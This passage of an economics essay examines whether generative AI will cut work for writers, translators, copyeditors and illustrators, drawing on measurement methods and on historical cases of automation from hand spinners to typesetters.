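# Whether AI's Effects on Jobs Fall on Particular Occupations as Earlier Automation Did: Evidence from Writers, Translators, Copyeditors and Illustrators

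## The four occupations and how a loss of work is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound from a written request. It reached the general public in 2022, first through image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and then, in November, through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Writers, translators, copyeditors and illustrators sell much the same things these programs produce, so economists studying AI's effect on jobs looked at them early. Earlier machines often sharply reduced the work in one trade while total employment kept growing, as when power looms displaced handloom weavers. Whether AI is doing the same to these four trades depends on how much paid work each has lost, which is hard to measure, partly because of who these workers are.

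### The work and who pays for it

Writers produce text for book and magazine publishers and for companies that want advertising copy, product descriptions or website articles. Copyeditors correct grammar and spelling in other people's writing, check facts and style, and suggest rewording. They work for newspapers, publishers and many firms outside publishing. Illustrators draw pictures for books, magazines and products such as greeting cards, wrapping paper and textiles, and some specialize in medical or scientific drawing.

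Translators convert written text from one language into another (interpreters do the same with speech), and they work on anything from hospital consent forms to user manuals and novels. Nearly all of them use software. Some of it retrieves sentences from earlier translations, and some produces a full machine translation that the translator then corrects. This correction, called post-editing, usually pays less per word than translating from scratch.

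Employees in these trades earn a salary. Freelancers mostly earn a piece rate, paid per word or per image, which they negotiate with each client. The US government's figures for the four occupations come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics pages *Writers and Authors*, *Interpreters and Translators*, *Editors* and *Craft and Fine Artists*. Most of these categories are broader than the trade itself.

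| Trade | Official category that contains it | Jobs, 2025 | Self-employed | Median wage of employees, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Writers and authors | 140,300 | 65% | $76,910 |
| Translators | Interpreters and translators | 73,900 | 28% | $60,170 |
| Copyeditors | Editors of all kinds | 105,000 | 9% | $77,920 |
| Illustrators | Craft and fine artists | 53,400 | 58% | $55,290 |

Roughly 150,000 of these 373,000 jobs, or four in ten, belong to people who work for themselves. The wage column leaves them out, and so does the monthly payroll count that makes the news. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Questions and answers about methods underlying the monthly employment report* that it draws its sample of employers from unemployment-insurance tax records, which do not cover most self-employment. If a magazine stops commissioning a freelance illustrator, the payroll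 count does not change. Europe has the same difficulty. In the EU in 2024, 45.1% of artists and writers worked for themselves, compared with 13.6% of all workers, according to Eurostat's *Culture statistics* (2025).

The broad categories also make losses hard to measure. Interpreters and translators are counted together, and the Bureau expects demand for sign language interpreters to grow as more deaf people make calls through video relay services, so the combined number could hold steady while translators lose work. Illustrators are counted with painters, sculptors and potters. Copyeditors are split across categories, so there is no clean official count of them. O*NET OnLine lists "Copy Editor" as a job title under *Proofreaders and Copy Markers*, although that category's definition excludes people whose main duty is editing copy.

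### What a loss could look like

Researchers can use data to test whether losses from AI are concentrated in a few occupations, whether they fall on everyone in an occupation or mainly on the young or less skilled, and whether they take the form of fewer jobs, lower prices or worse work.

If newcomers lost work in many occupations at once while experienced people in the same jobs carried on as before, age or skill would matter more than occupation, and the comparison with the handloom weavers would be poor. A loss of work also may not show up as a lost job. A translator may keep every client at two thirds of the old rate, or keep the same income but spend the day correcting machine output. A study that counts only jobs would find no change in either case.

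### Tasks, substitutes and complements

Economists usually start from tasks, the pieces of work that make up an occupation. *Interpreters and Translators*, a page in the US Department of Labor's O*NET OnLine database of occupations, lists tasks such as rewriting documents in another language, proofreading translated material, and discussing requirements and fees with clients. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard model, in which a firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper, the worker or the machine. Substitution occurs when the machine gets a task that the firm would otherwise have paid a person to do. But the firm needs all the tasks done before it can sell anything, so a machine that drafts cheaply can make the person who checks the draft and deals with the client more valuable. In that case, the machine complements the worker.

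Most tools fall somewhere between the two. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, work through a firm that writes reports with software (A) and human time (H), where output is

Y = (0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity of substitution, the ease with which one input can stand in for the other, is 1/(1 − ρ). The firm starts with 10 units of each and produces 10 reports. Then an upgrade doubles what the software can do. With an elasticity of 0.5, meaning that the inputs replace each other poorly, the same staff turn out 13.3 reports. With an elasticity of 5 they turn out 14.8. That gap looks modest until one works out how much human time the firm now needs for its original 10 reports: about 6.7 units if the elasticity is 0.5, and only 1.8 if it is 5.

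The effect on workers also depends on which tasks the machine takes over. Both papers draw on the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who distinguish a job's expert tasks from its inexpert ones. When a machine takes over the inexpert tasks, the remaining work demands more skill, so fewer people can do it and pay tends to rise. When it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so pay falls, though the number of people doing the job may grow. Economists call this de-skilling, and it would look like an improvement if measured by headcount alone.

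### Exposure

Many forecasts of which jobs AI will affect use a measure called exposure, which is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers typically have people or a language model rate each of the occupation's tasks in the government database, then average the ratings. Eloundou and colleagues (2024), for instance, had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate how fully a language model could automate each task. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) added actual use by counting the requests that people sent to Anthropic's Claude for each task in late 2025. Steele and Cruz compared these scores for 872 occupations. The average is 0.32 for the GPT-4 ratings and 0.08 for the measure that includes use, though commentators tend to quote the two as if they meant the same thing.

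The scores also rank occupations differently. Of the seven that Steele and Cruz compare, one based on the wording of AI patents ranks wastewater treatment operators first, while one based on survey ratings of human abilities ranks genetic counselors first.

These scores do not measure job losses. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the ratings apply to tasks as firms organize them today, but a firm that adopts AI may reorganize its work and eliminate some tasks. The scores include no wages, prices or costs, and no estimate of whether anyone will adopt the technology. They rest on opinions about what AI can do, which go out of date. Researchers also disagree on whether a high score means that an occupation will disappear or merely change. Exposure scores are useful for choosing which occupations to examine, but finding out what happened to those occupations requires other data.

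### Demand elasticity

A tool that saves time need not reduce the total amount of work, because it also makes the work cheaper and customers may buy more of it. Demand elasticity measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to a fall in price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price cut raises the quantity bought by about 0.5%, and at 1.5, by about 1.5%.

Suppose clients buy 100 illustrations a year and each takes 10 hours, which makes 1,000 hours of work. AI cuts the job to 4 hours, and the price falls in proportion, to 40% of what it was. If clients went on buying 100 illustrations, 400 hours would remain. With an elasticity of 0.5 they buy about 158, and 632 hours remain. With an elasticity of 1.5 they buy about 395, and illustrators need to put in 1,581 hours, well over half as much again as before. The general formula is

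hours = 1,000 × 0.4^(1 − elasticity)

and it gives exactly 1,000 when the elasticity is 1. That is the break-even point: below it the tool shrinks the total amount of work, and above it the tool expands it.

In both versions the price of an illustration drops by 60%, so a survey of piece rates would show the same drop whether illustrators' hours fell by more than a third or rose by more than half. Telling the two apart would require data on hours or income.

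Economists call the hopeful version the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that using a fuel more efficiently could raise the total amount burned. Steele and Cruz add the condition that human skill must remain a necessary part of the product. The example meets this condition because each illustration still takes a person 4 hours. If a machine does the whole job, the hours do not return, however elastic demand is. Even where total hours rise, the extra work may not go to the people who had the work before.

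### Difference-in-differences

Measuring AI's effect on an occupation requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose a freelance platform, a website where clients post jobs and independent workers bid for them, lists 100 writing jobs a week before ChatGPT's release and 60 a week a year later. AI may not explain the whole drop, because the economy may have slowed or the website may have lost customers to a rival.

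Difference-in-differences is a method for separating these causes. It compares the change in the affected group with the change over the same period in a similar group that the technology does not touch. Suppose that manual jobs on the same website, which a chatbot cannot do, went from 100 to 90. Had writing jobs merely followed them, there would now be 90. There are 60, which is two thirds of 90, so writing fell by a third relative to manual work. (All these figures are invented.)

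The estimate depends on the assumption that the two kinds of work would have moved together without AI. Suppose clients had ordered an unusual amount of web copy during the pandemic and were going to cut back anyway, so that writing jobs would have dropped to 75 without AI. Then AI reduced them from 75 to 60, or by a fifth. Researchers check the assumption by looking at whether the two groups moved together in the years before. That helps, but it can't rule out a new shock that arrives at the same time as the technology. Remote work is the obvious candidate, because it spread only shortly before generative AI and suits many of the same jobs. In data that Steele and Cruz cite, the correlation between jobs that people can do from home and jobs that generative AI can do is 0.7.

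AI can also affect the comparison group. If clients use the money they save on writing to buy more manual work, manual jobs increase because of AI, and the method overstates writers' loss of work.

### What each kind of data can show

Job postings respond quickly to changes in demand, since a client who starts using a chatbot can stop advertising the same week. Advertisements on freelance platforms often include a budget, so researchers can track prices as well as the number of jobs. But a posting shows only an intention to hire. Postings also leave out unadvertised work from regular clients, which may be most of an established translator's work. The US government's survey of job openings does not break them down by occupation, so researchers use commercial job boards and freelance platforms instead.

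Payroll records come from the companies that process wages for employers. They can include each worker's age, job title and pay for each month, so they are the best source for testing whether young employees lose work first. They don't cover freelancers.

Official surveys are more representative, but each has gaps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' main occupational survey covers about 830 occupations and 1.1 million workplaces. It excludes the self-employed and has no information on age, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*. It also pools three years of responses, which blurs a sudden fall, and the Bureau warns against relying on it for trends.

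The household survey covers freelancers because its interviewers question people rather than firms, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses it to count self-employed workers in each occupation. But it reaches only about 60,000 households a month, and total US employment has to move by some 600,000 in a month before the change exceeds the survey's margin of error, according to the Bureau's *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*. In a small occupation, sampling error can hide real changes. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series that the St. Louis Federal Reserve publishes from this survey, shows 72,000 full-time salaried writers in 2003, 86,000 in 2004 and 70,000 in 2005. These swings of nearly a fifth in each direction came long before generative AI, and they are a reason to distrust any single year's drop.

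Employment statistics also miss lost side work. The European survey records detailed occupation only for a person's main job, Eurostat notes, and one in ten artists and writers in the EU has more than one job. An illustrator who teaches by day and loses every evening commission is still counted as a teacher. Even a full-time freelancer who loses half of their clients still counts as one employed person.

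Trade associations can survey their own translators, authors or illustrators about things no official survey covers, such as whether a client has replaced them with AI, how their rates have changed, and how much of their week they now spend correcting machine output. The respondents may not be representative, because people who have lost work have more reason to respond and those who have left the trade may no longer be members. Respondents also seldom know why a client stopped sending work. Many of these surveys run only once, so there is no earlier figure to compare with.

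## Machines that replaced single trades, 1780s to 1980

Between the 1780s and 1980, machines took most of the work from several trades that had each supported tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Four cases are useful for comparison with AI: Britain's hand spinners and hand-loom weavers, the stocking knitters of the English Midlands, American telephone operators, and typesetters.

### Hand spinners

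In 1770, spinning yarn on a wheel at home probably employed more people in Britain than any other work except farming. Nearly all the spinners were women and children, who were paid by the amount they spun and fitted the work around harvests and housework. The economic historian Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, puts their number at about 700,000, or 8% of the population. Up to a fifth of all women and children did some spinning, according to *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023).

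New spinning machines cut the labor needed to spin cotton by more than 99%. Spinning 100 pounds took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours on the first version of the spinning mule around 1780, and 300 hours on power-assisted mules around 1795, according to figures that *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) takes from earlier historians. Factories took over cotton spinning first, then wool and flax. The less skilled spinners lost their work soonest. An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, cites a report from Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire that the machines were pushing out "the inferior spinners". Those who remained had to spin finer thread for the same price per pound, so they worked longer for the same money.

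Factory spinning paid roughly twice as much as hand spinning in the 1790s, according to Humphries and Schneider in *Stranded spinsters* (2018), but few hand spinners could get the jobs. There were too few early mills, and they stood beside fast rivers, often far from the villages where women had spun. By 1851 factory spinning employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of these workers were men and boys.

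Schneider compared the writer Arthur Young's descriptions of villages around 1770 with the same villages' answers to a government survey of poverty in 1834. Around 1770, women had work almost everywhere, and over 40% of the villages reported spinning. In 1834 none did, and half reported that women could find little work or only irregular work. The evidence comes from local observers' descriptions, as nobody yet counted the unemployed. Demand for farm labor was also falling in these years, so the machines probably do not explain all of the change. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

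### Hand-loom weavers

The same spinning machines made weavers prosperous for a time, because the mills produced large amounts of cheap yarn that had to be woven. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned 93% more on average than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building laborer's. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so people crowded into it, including many former spinners.

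Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in the 1780s but never made a profit from it. William Horrocks's loom of 1802 was the first to succeed commercially. The number of power looms then grew slowly for two decades and very fast after that. Allen's estimates for cotton show how the change progressed.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | none |
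| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | about 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Weavers' pay fell long before their numbers did. In the series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, average weekly earnings dropped from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. The number of weavers kept growing until 1820 and stayed near its peak for another decade. Weavers made up part of the loss by working longer. They are thought to have worked four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s they may have worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

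Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for this collapse, but the dates fit only partly. In 1820 power looms wove a tenth of the cloth, and factories employed about 11,000 weavers, compared with 240,000 working at home. Even with that small share, power looms can push down prices at the margin, but overcrowding in an open trade must have caused much of the early fall in pay. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered and why the trade disappeared after 1835.

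Acemoglu and Johnson think hand-loom weavers stayed in their trade more because they lacked alternatives than because, as one historian they cite argued, they were stubborn men who would not give up their independence for factory discipline. Factories were not yet hiring in large numbers, spinning was already mechanized, and Lancashire, where a disproportionate share of the weavers lived, had no other booming industry. The factories also hired mostly women to run the looms, and paid them less than hand-loom weavers had earned.

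Horrocks's loom averaged 35 passes of the thread a minute, against about 65 for a good weaver at home. Allen calculates that it paid anyway because it ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, women's wages were low, and a new machine for preparing the yarn let one weaver and an assistant run two looms. Its profitability also depended on the high price of hand weaving. If weavers had earned only what they did before the boom, the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed it did not reach until around 1820. Delivery times mattered too. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a contemporary account in which some power-woven cloth cost slightly more than hand-woven, but the factory owner could promise a delivery date, while an employer of cottage weavers could not tell within two or three weeks when the cloth would come back.

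The contrast between spinning and weaving confused economists at the time. David Ricardo, the most influential of them, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying that he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress was the likely cause, though no document proves it. They attribute his earlier optimism to spinning, where workers displaced by machines had moved into weaving. Spinners may have done so in Lancashire, but Schneider's evidence from the rest of the country suggests that most women who lost spinning work found nothing comparable, so spinning probably gave less reason for optimism than Ricardo knew.

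### Factory weaving and the demand for cloth

Weaving as a whole did not shrink along with the hand trade. The growth is clearest in the American industry, which the economist James Bessen has studied. Over the 19th century, machines removed 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile jobs quadrupled, according to Slate (2013). Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, so demand was elastic in the previous section's terms.

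If weaving a yard of cloth came to take a fiftieth of the labor and four times as many people were weaving, output rose 200-fold. If the price had fallen as far as the labor per yard, and nothing else had changed, this would imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1.35. But America's population and incomes also grew enormously, which would have increased cloth sales at any price, so price cuts explain less of the growth than this rough estimate suggests. On the other hand, the cost of raw cotton and machinery kept the price from falling as far as the labor per yard, which would make the elasticity higher.

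In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) traces two centuries of American textile, steel and car production and finds that employment in each industry rose while demand was elastic, then fell once customers had most of what they wanted and further price cuts raised sales only slightly.

How far Britain followed this pattern is less clear. Acemoglu and Johnson write that power-loom weaving there never employed nearly as many people as hand weaving had at its peak. Allen counts 400,000 power looms in 1860. If each weaver tended two, that would mean about 200,000 weavers, not so far below the hand-weaving peak of 240,000, but there would have been fewer if they tended more. Either way, the new jobs came some 40 years after the hand-loom weavers' pay collapsed, went mostly to other people, and required different skills. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, finds that much of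 the labor saved in 19th-century cotton weaving came from what factory weavers learned on the job, not from the inventions themselves.

### Framework knitters and the complaint about quality

The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire made stockings on the stocking frame, a hand-operated knitting machine dating from 1589. They typically rented the frame from a hosier, the merchant who supplied the yarn and bought the stockings, and were paid by the piece. Britain had roughly 25,000 to 30,000 frames around 1812.

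Framework knitters objected to a cheaper way of using the machine they already had. A knitter made a proper stocking by shaping it to the leg on the frame, with finished edges that a seamer then joined. Some hosiers instead had knitters make flat sheets of fabric on wide frames. Workers then cut stocking shapes from these with scissors and sewed them up. These "cut-ups" took less labor and skill, but their raw edges tended to unravel.

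The knitters argued that cut-ups undercut the price of properly shaped stockings. They also argued that, because customers could hardly tell the two apart in the shop, each pair that fell to pieces made people less willing to pay for any stocking from the district, so even knitters who never made cut-ups would lose work. They objected as well to hosiers taking on "colts", workers who had not served an apprenticeship.

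In March 1811 knitters near Nottingham began breaking frames in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. These first Luddites mostly targeted frames that made cut-ups or belonged to hosiers who paid below the customary rates. (Luddites elsewhere had different targets, such as power looms in Lancashire.) The Nottingham knitters destroyed roughly 1,000 frames within a year, and Parliament responded in 1812 by making frame-breaking punishable by death. They also sought a legal ban on cut-ups. Their bill passed the House of Commons that summer, but the Lords rejected it.

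Historians generally accept that hosiers passed off cut-ups as properly shaped stockings, which angered knitters and some other hosiers. They disagree about how much of the knitters' poverty this explains. The historian E. P. Thompson took the grievance seriously as a defense of the whole trade's standards. Others give more weight to the war with France, which closed export markets, to high food prices, and to men's switch from knee breeches to trousers, which ended their need for long, fine stockings. Frame rents made the poverty worse, because owners collected rent on every frame and so had a reason to spread the work thinly over as many knitters as possible. A ban on cut-ups would probably not have restored the old pay, since by the 1840s knitters who made properly shaped stockings were also very poor.

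Framework knitting, like weaving, grew while its pay fell. A count in 1844 recorded about 48,000 frames, and many knitters took home well under ten shillings a week. Steam-powered knitting machines replaced the hand frame only in the second half of the century. By then many of the knitters' children could find work in hosiery factories or in Leicester's growing shoe industry, while older knitters often stayed at the frame until they stopped working.

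### Telephone operators

In 1920 most American telephone calls went through an operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half its workforce. They were mostly young women, and the company hired no Black operators until after 1940. As the network grew, connecting calls by hand became slow and expensive, so AT&T's local companies began changing to dial telephones, which let callers connect their own calls. Each changeover, called a cutover, took only a few minutes.

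*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities using the different dates at which they switched to dial telephone service. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. The study applies the difference-in-differences method to census records from 1910 to 1940 for 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Larger cities were more likely to switch, so the estimates allow for different trends in cities of different sizes. Before the switches, employment had followed similar trends in the cities that switched and those that did not.

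After a cutover to dial service, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell almost at once by 50% to 80%. The loss did not show in national totals for years because the telephone network was growing so quickly elsewhere. The industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when nearly a third of AT&T's telephones already had dials. The total dropped to 153,000 in 1940. The occupation had also aged by then. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 28% of operators, down from 69% in 1920. The remaining work, such as long-distance calls and emergencies, was more complicated and went to experienced staff.

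Tracking the women who lost their jobs was harder because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that descendants had put online to find about 27,000 operators in the next census, ten years later. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood.

A cutover reduced an operator's chance of still being an operator a decade later by about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third. Older women fared worst, with operators over 25 about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs tended to be in occupations that paid 5% less than their old one, while similar operators in other cities had moved to occupations that paid 8% more. These figures use the average pay for each occupation, so they would miss a woman who took a badly paid job in a well-paid occupation. A government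 survey of 78 operators displaced in two cities found 51 employed a year later, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower wages.

Women who reached working age after the cutover did much better. The share of young women in work hardly changed, although the operator jobs were gone. More became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and more became waitresses, at lower pay. The youngest were the most likely to become waitresses. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before.

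This evidence is encouraging but has limits. Operator jobs were only about 2% of young women's employment at any one time, so a local economy had relatively few jobs to replace. The estimated effect on overall employment is close to zero but too imprecise to firmly rule out a loss as large as the loss of operator jobs. Employment did fall after cutovers in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, so new work seems to have appeared mainly where employers were already hiring.

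### Typesetters

Typesetters, or compositors, went through mechanization twice, with opposite results. Until the 1880s they assembled each page by hand from individual metal letters. In 1886 the *New York Tribune* began using Ottmar Mergenthaler's Linotype, which cast whole lines of metal type from what an operator typed at a keyboard. One operator could do the work of several hand compositors.

Some compositors lost their jobs, but the trade grew. Cheaper typesetting let newspapers print more pages and publishers issue more titles. The American printers' union, the International Typographical Union, insisted that its own members run the machines at union wages, and it controlled enough of the supply of skilled printers to achieve this in most large cities. The United States had more compositors in 1930 than in 1910, and they were among the better-paid manual workers.

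The second change came in the 1960s and 1970s, with photographic typesetting and computers. Before then, a reporter typed a story and a compositor typed it again on the Linotype. Once the reporter's keystrokes could go straight to the typesetting equipment, nobody needed to retype the story. Printing more pages could not bring the compositors' jobs back, because an extra page no longer required a compositor.

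The union resisted, and automation was one of the issues in its 114-day New York newspaper strike of 1962–63. In 1974 the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* guaranteed about 1,800 printers their jobs for life in return for the right to automate. The *Times* printed its last Linotype edition in 1978. Many of its printers retrained to paste up pages of photographic type, a job that computers later eliminated. Elsewhere employers were often freer to cut staff or to give the remaining keyboard work to lower-paid typists.

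### How the cases compare

Whether pay or jobs fell first depended largely on how people were employed. Weavers and knitters worked at home for a piece rate in trades that almost anyone could enter, and for decades their pay fell and their hours grew longer while their numbers held steady or rose. Telephone operators earned a wage from a single employer, and their jobs disappeared when their exchange switched to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross find no clear fall in young women's local wages after the switch, though their data could miss a change of up to 10%. Freelance translators and illustrators are closer to the weavers, since they are also paid by the piece and have no employer to lay them off.

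Machines could replace workers quickly at one site but took decades to spread across an industry. A single telephone exchange changed over in minutes, but AT&T did not convert its last one until 1978, about 60 years after it began. Power looms took about four decades from Horrocks's patent to weave 95% of British cotton cloth, with most of the increase in the 25 years after 1820.

The machines did not consistently replace the least skilled or the worst paid workers, though low pay did not reliably protect workers either. Spinning machines displaced the weaker spinners first, and the dial telephone mainly put beginners out of work. But the Linotype replaced a craft that took years to learn, and Allen argues that weaving was mechanized because weavers had become expensive. He makes the same argument about spinning, but other historians dispute it. Schneider's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*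 reports that spinners' wages did not rise in the 18th century, so inventors cannot have been responding to rising wages.

In most of these cases the new work went largely to people other than the workers who had lost their jobs. Women ran the power looms, men and boys took over half the jobs in the spinning mills, and the secretaries of the 1930s were mostly too young to have been operators before the cutover. The Linotype is the main exception, because a union was strong enough to claim the new machines. The next generation's prospects depended on what other work was nearby. A girl leaving school in an American city in the 1920s could learn to type, whereas a spinner's daughter in rural Suffolk in the 1820s might have had only seasonal farm work.

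## Computers, routine tasks and the forecasts that spared creative work, 1980 to 2023

Computers, which ended the compositors' trade in the 1970s, spread through offices and factories over the next four decades. Economists developed a theory of which tasks computers could take over, and in 2013 two Oxford researchers used a revised version to forecast which occupations would be automated next. They rated writers and illustrators among the safest.

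### Rules that a programmer can write down

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Adding up a ledger and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line are both routine, because a programmer can specify every step in advance. Many tasks that people find easy are not routine in this sense. Most adults can read scrawled handwriting on a check, but in 2003 nobody could state the rules for doing it.

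Autor and colleagues tested the theory that computers substitute for workers in routine tasks and complement them in nonroutine ones, such as solving new problems or persuading people. For example, a lawyer with a searchable database of cases does better research and is worth more to clients. They matched US records of who held which job from 1960 to 1998 with the government's descriptions of what each job involved. From the 1970s on, Americans did less routine work and more nonroutine work. The change was largest in industries that computerized fastest, and it hardly showed in the 1960s, before computers had spread. Almost half of the resulting rise in demand for college graduates came from changes within occupations, which a count of jobs by occupation would miss.

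Creative work and complex communication were considered safe from automation. Language software of the time failed on idioms, metaphors and ungrammatical sentences, which make up much of what translators and editors deal with. In a footnote, Autor and colleagues mention neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, as a technology that had so far played little part.

The routine jobs that computers and industrial machinery took over mostly paid middling wages. Nonroutine work is at both ends of the pay scale, done by managers and scientists at the top and by cleaners, waiters and nursing aides at the bottom, so job growth was concentrated there. Figures in Autor and Thompson (2025), *Expertise*, show this pattern in the United States. Between 1980 and 2018, the share of employment in production jobs fell from 16.6% to about 8.6%, and the share in clerical jobs fell from 16.2% to about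 12.5%. The share of professionals and managers rose from 28.5% to nearly 39%, and that of service workers, the lowest paid of these groups, rose from 9.4% to nearly 14%.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo turned this into a general account of automation, which they summarize in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Their account starts from the identity that workers' total pay equals the value of what the economy produces multiplied by labor's share of that value. Automation changes both the value of output and labor's share of it.

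When a machine takes over a task, labor's share of output falls (the displacement effect). The machine also makes production cheaper, so output grows and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do, including tasks in other industries (the productivity effect). Whether workers gain overall depends on which effect is larger. For example, if automation reduces labor's share from 60% to 50%, output must grow by a fifth to keep total pay the same.

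A machine might bring growth on that scale if it does the work far more cheaply than people, but one that costs nearly as much as the workers it replaces brings hardly any, and in the example total pay falls by almost a sixth. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save so little "so-so" technologies, and their examples include automated telephone menus and supermarket self-checkouts. Horrocks's power loom of 1802 was close to this type, since it could compete with hand weavers only while their pay was unusually high.

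The third effect is that technology creates new tasks, and labor's share rises again when people do them. For example, the government's description of photographers now includes retouching digital images with specialized software, which it did not in 1977. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new kinds of work tend to require new expertise and to pay a premium for it.

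Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987 displacement reduced American demand for labor by about 0.5% a year and new tasks added back about as much. From 1987 to 2017 displacement rose to about 0.7% a year, while new tasks added only about 0.35%. They inferred both effects from changes in labor's share of income within each industry, without observing the tasks themselves, so anything else that shifts that share, such as weaker unions or greater market power, could distort the estimates.

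### Industrial robots and the workers in shrinking occupations

Acemoglu and Restrepo's best-known direct measurement, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), compared 722 local labor markets in the United States with different exposure to industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had counted robots by local area, so they estimated each area's exposure. They took the growth in robots per worker in each industry and weighted it by the share of the local workforce that industry had employed before robots spread. An area with many car plants therefore scored higher than one with many insurance offices.

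American firms might have bought robots for reasons that also affected jobs, such as a slump in their sales. To separate the effect of robots from these other causes, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in five European countries to predict adoption in the same American industries. If an industry also automated in Denmark and Italy, the reason was probably better robots rather than conditions in the United States.

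Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of local people in work by about 0.4 percentage points and local wages by about 0.8%, compared with places that had no robots. After allowing for other places' gains from cheaper goods, they put the national effect at 0.2 points and 0.4%, or about three jobs lost per robot. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period they studied, so the total loss was several hundred thousand jobs, which is large for the towns concerned but small for the country. The national estimates depend more on their model of trade between areas than the local ones do. Carmakers bought far more robots than any other industry, but Acemoglu and Restrepo still find losses when they separate the car industry from the rest.

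This study describes places, but people can move or change occupations. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), Edin, Evans and colleagues followed Swedish workers for nearly three decades. They compared people who worked in 1985 in occupations that later shrank sharply with similar people in other occupations. By 2013 the first group had earned 2% to 5% less in total. The lowest earners in each shrinking occupation lost about 8% to 11%, partly through unemployment and time spent retraining.

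The average loss is surprisingly small compared with the ruin of the hand-loom weavers. These occupations declined over decades, so many people had time to move, or could stay on while employers stopped hiring. Sweden also pays for much of its workers' retraining. A freelancer whose clients all switch to software in the same year may have neither that time nor that support.

### Simple tasks and expert tasks

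Pay rose in many routine occupations, although routine-task theory implied that it would fall as computers reduced demand for routine work. Autor and Thompson explain this by noting that an occupation combines tasks of different difficulty. Workers must be able to do every task that machines do not do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation. Losing inexpert tasks therefore tends to raise an occupation's pay and reduce its employment, while losing expert tasks tends to lower pay and increase employment.

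They illustrate this with two office jobs that computers changed a great deal. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements. Once software did this, they spent more time on problems that require training. Inventory clerks used to check stock against specifications and compute prices. Once computers took over these harder tasks, the job was mostly counting, stocking and weighing.

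| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The two jobs would have had similar exposure scores. But pay rose by 39% in one as employment fell, and pay fell by 13% in the other as employment rose.

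To test the idea, Autor and Thompson compared the government's 1977 and 2018 task descriptions for 303 occupations. They measured the expertise in each task by the rarity of the words describing it, on the theory that specialists need specialist vocabulary. When the average expertise of an occupation's tasks rose, its wages tended to rise and its employment to fall relative to other occupations. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to grow in both pay and employment.

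The pattern is statistically solid, but changes in expertise alone account for less than 4% of the variation in wage growth between occupations and about 2% of the variation in employment growth. Autor and Thompson also could not firmly tell whether the same people earned more or whether average pay rose because less skilled workers left. Their model assumes elastic demand, but they acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because businesses did not want much more bookkeeping.

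Telephone operators do not fit Autor and Thompson's model at all. They are one of four occupations whose employment collapsed between 1980 and 2018, and in one of the main tests the link between expertise and employment appears only when Autor and Thompson leave those four out. The model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that no machine can do, so it cannot describe an occupation that machines take over almost entirely. That is one of the possible outcomes for writers, translators, copyeditors and illustrators.

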